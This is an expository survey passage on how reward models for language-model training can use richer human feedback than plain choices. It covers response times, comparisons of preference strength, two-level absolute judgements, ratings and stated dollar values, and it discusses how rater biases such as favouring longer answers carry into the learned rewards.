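People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account from psychology, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. A larger reward gap makes it build up faster. If the average speed is v, each boundary is a distance a from the start and the noise has unit variance, then

choice probability = σ(2av)

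average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

With a = 1, raising v from 2 to 5 moves the choice probability from 98.2% to almost 100%, a change that would take thousands of choices to measure well. The average decision time falls by more than half, from 0.48 to 0.20. But decision times, like choices, can only be used to estimate how fast evidence builds up, which depends on both the gap and the rater's sensitivity.

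Actual response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how long the answers are. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups where they should mean roughly the same thing, such as judgements by one person.

1. Sort the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the end, so that every chosen answer should score higher than its rejected partner.
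3. Train the reward model to make this ranking likely. At each place in the ranking, a comparison with predicted gap s has probability e^s divided by the sum of the same term over all the comparisons not yet placed.

For example, suppose a group has one fast and one slow choice. If the reward model predicts a gap of 2 for the fast choice and 1 for the slow one, the ranking has a probability of 49%. If the predictions are swapped, the probability is 22%. A group with only one real comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

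The method assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to have larger reward gaps, so it doesn't need a formula for converting response times into rewards. If the answers are varied enough, the resulting order of the gaps can determine the ratios of the gaps, as it does when all pairs share one error curve.

In simulations with known rewards, *ResponseRank* needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a Bradley–Terry model. Each group in the simulations had its own random response speed, and a method that converted response times directly into reward gaps did worse than ignoring the times. Shuffling the times within *ResponseRank* removed much of its advantage.

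Real response times were less useful in MultiPref, a preference dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, with four people judging each pair. Ranking by response time performed poorly, even within groups of judgements by the same person on texts of similar length. The raters also had to grade and justify their preferences, which may have hidden any link between response time and strength of preference. Ranking by the raters' own grades improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

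Ranking pairs by how many of the four raters agreed improved accuracy by 3.0 points, and the resulting model reached Bradley–Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement is only a rough measure of the choice probability, so it adds no new kind of information about the reward. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all four votes could use it too.

A bias that raters share could do more damage when the method uses response times than when it uses choices alone. Raters need time to check a proof, but they can see almost immediately which answer is longer. If they fall back on length when a comparison is hard, many of their worst choices may be among their quickest, and the method would treat these as strong preferences.

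### Comparisons of comparisons

A more direct approach is to show raters two preferences and ask which is stronger. A rater might say that correcting the ibuprofen dose matters more than improving the poem. Pareto dismissed such judgements in 1909, but decision analysts have built scales of value from related ones since the 1990s.

If the answers are varied enough, judgements about which improvement is larger determine all the reward gaps up to one common factor, including gaps on different prompts. In principle, a developer can use this information, which plain choices don't provide, to trade off one prompt against another. These judgements also avoid the assumption behind choice probabilities that an improvement matters more when raters notice it more easily. However, they require people to be able to compare improvements to unrelated answers.

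Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, built such labels into DPO. With m_s as the trained model's implied reward gap for the stronger preference and m_w as its gap for the weaker one, the loss is

−log σ( m_s − m_w )

Training treats m_w as a fixed number, because otherwise it could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. It also limits m_w to between 0 and 10 and takes it from a slowly changing copy of the model, because otherwise the gaps could keep increasing each other.

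The labels in the main experiment came from scores that language models had assigned to individual answers in UltraFeedback. Chittepu and colleagues paired preferences in two ways. Random pairing often puts a weak preference in the role of m_w, so the model learns nothing from it directly. Balanced pairing makes every preference the stronger one equally often. A separate reward model evaluated the answers of the trained 3-billion-parameter models.

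| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | Correlation with UltraFeedback score gaps | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| DPO with score gaps as margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, balanced pairing | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |

Random pairing did slightly better than using the score gaps as margins, although it used only which gap was larger. The high accuracy of balanced pairing depends little on preference strength. When Chittepu and colleagues flipped half of the strength labels at random, which removes all their information, its accuracy rose slightly. The win rates and correlations fell for both kinds of pairing, so the strength labels contributed to those. Real mistakes would probably be most common where two preferences are about equally strong, and such mistakes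 would matter less than random flips.

They also paired 5,000 preferences at random and had GPT-4.1 judge which preference in each pair was stronger. It called 7.9% of the pairs ties and agreed with the UltraFeedback scores on 75.4% of the rest. The model trained with these judgements won 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the model that used score gaps as margins won 56.9%. Accuracy at picking the better answer was about the same as with ordinary DPO. Both sets of labels came from language models, so the experiments don't show how well people can make these judgements.

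Raters who overvalue length will also exaggerate how much better a long answer is. Comparing the strengths of their preferences then gives the correct order of the gaps in βr + c, which includes the bias.

### Two reference levels for single answers

So far, every measurement has compared answers with each other, which leaves an arbitrary constant in the rewards. Judging single answers against a fixed standard can remove it. In the Gaussian model of Fang and colleagues, each answer has a mean reward r and a spread s, which describes how much its perceived value varies. The choice probability is

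Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

Multiplying every mean and spread by the same factor never changes a choice probability, so choices can't determine the scale either. For example, if two answers have means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1, the first is chosen 76% of the time. With means of 2 and 0 and spreads of 2, the probability is still 76%.

The remedy is to ask raters whether each answer is above each of two reference levels, τ₁ and τ₂, for example whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. The shares of raters who place the answer above τ₁ and τ₂ are q₁ and q₂, respectively.

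1. Under the Gaussian model, q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).
2. Applying the inverse of Φ gives z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s, two equations for the two unknowns.
3. Subtracting them gives s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and then r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the level for "acceptable" is 0 and the level for "excellent" is 1, an answer that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call excellent has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean and spread are both 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it excellent, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. One reference level would not be enough to find both the mean and the spread, because it gives only one equation.

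Rating single answers as "acceptable" or "excellent" makes the distance between those two levels the unit of reward and puts scores for a poem and a program on the same scale. This requires both words to mean the same thing for every prompt, and raters to judge single answers by the same standards they use when choosing between two. A developer could also use one of these levels as a fixed threshold for refusing.

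In a simulation, the model with two reference levels recovered both the means and the spreads, while models trained only on choices did not. Fang and colleagues then used four real datasets in which raters often disagreed. On MultiPref, a 3-billion-parameter reward model reached 71.7% on RewardBench with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with the Gaussian model and 78.4% to 82.1% with reference levels added. When the model selected the best of several answers, penalising answers with a large spread improved the results.

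These gains are weaker evidence for the theory than the simulation is. The reference labels came from an existing reward model or a language model rather than from people. The model scored each answer, and the researchers divided the scores into three bands. This gives a single verdict per answer instead of the shares q₁ and q₂. The competing methods received no such labels, so part of the improvement may come simply from learning from a stronger judge.

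A related method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses labels of good, normal and bad to tie each answer to a band on a rating scale. The labels changed average accuracy on three benchmarks by one percentage point or less. This is unsurprising because choosing the better answer doesn't require the absolute ratings to be right.

A shared bias also remains here, because a judge who favours length will call more long answers excellent. The bias would matter less if the levels depended on something other than the judge's taste, such as whether a program passes its tests.

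### Ratings

Ratings of single answers, for example from 1 to 5, also put answers to different prompts on one scale. Regression models usually assume that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5, but this may not be true.

Wang and colleagues had the same annotators rate both answers and then state a preference. The strength of preference correlated with the difference in helpfulness ratings at 0.90. When the ratings were equal, annotators consistently preferred one answer 45.5% of the time, so preferences captured differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

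A reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, slightly above the 92.7% of the best model trained on preferences alone. Training the ratings model further on preferences raised its score to 93.7%. The two kinds of data therefore seem to complement each other, but the differences are small and RewardBench tests only whether a model puts answers in the right order.

The close agreement between ratings and preferences partly reflects how the researchers prepared the data. For each pair, they averaged only the three most similar preference grades, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. This raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.84. When training on preferences, they also left out pairs with an average near zero. These steps made the remaining labels more consistent but removed many of the informative close pairs.

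Ratings don't remove a bias that affects both ratings and preferences. Annotators rated the second answer as more helpful on 39.3% of pairs and the first on 33.9%, a tilt similar to the one in their preferences. If that tilt is a bias, asking for ratings did not correct it.

### Stated monetary value

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with a better one. Money has a meaningful scale, since a $5 improvement is worth five $1 improvements. Five labelers gave more than 25,000 such values for conversations from public datasets. Whitfill and Slocum reported that each judgement took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary choice.

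The reward model then learns by minimising the squared error

( r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w )²

where w is the stated value. With enough data on every pair, this gives the average value of each improvement, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on it selects the best available language model. The proof assumes that the stated values are correct and that people's utility is linear in money. In practice, they divided each labeler's values by that labeler's standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums doesn't dominate. This discards the dollar scale and assumes that all labelers care about improvements to a similar degree. It keeps the ratios between gaps, which is enough for training with a fixed divergence budget, though not for weighing a better answer against a cost in dollars.

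The values look sensible in the published examples. A labeler assigned 6.34 to replacing an error message with a real answer about data structures, and 0.13 to a slightly more informative explanation of the nuclear family. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the values predicted the labeled values with 56% less squared error than a model trained with DPO on choices. But squared error depends on units, and DPO's rewards are in units of rater noise, so even a model with perfect ratios would do badly on this test if its scale were wrong.

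Whitfill and Slocum report that language models trained on the values did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which they attribute to prioritizing the most valuable improvements. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers, so it tests only indirectly whether the trained model improved where people had the most at stake.

Stated values can reveal a large gap that most raters miss. Suppose again that 20% of raters notice the dangerous ibuprofen dose and would pay $50 for the safe answer, while the others see no difference. Suppose also that every rater would pay 20 cents to correct a spelling mistake. The averages, $10 and 20 cents, put the two improvements in the right order, although $10 is only a fifth of what raters who notice the danger would pay. A Bradley–Terry fit would reverse the order, because only 60% of raters choose the safe dose while almost all choose the correct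 spelling.

Averaging the raters' dollar values works only if some raters notice the problem and the others make no consistent mistake. If nobody notices the problem with the dose, the average value is close to zero. And if everyone would pay an extra dollar for a longer answer that is no better, the reward model will learn that the extra length is worth a dollar.
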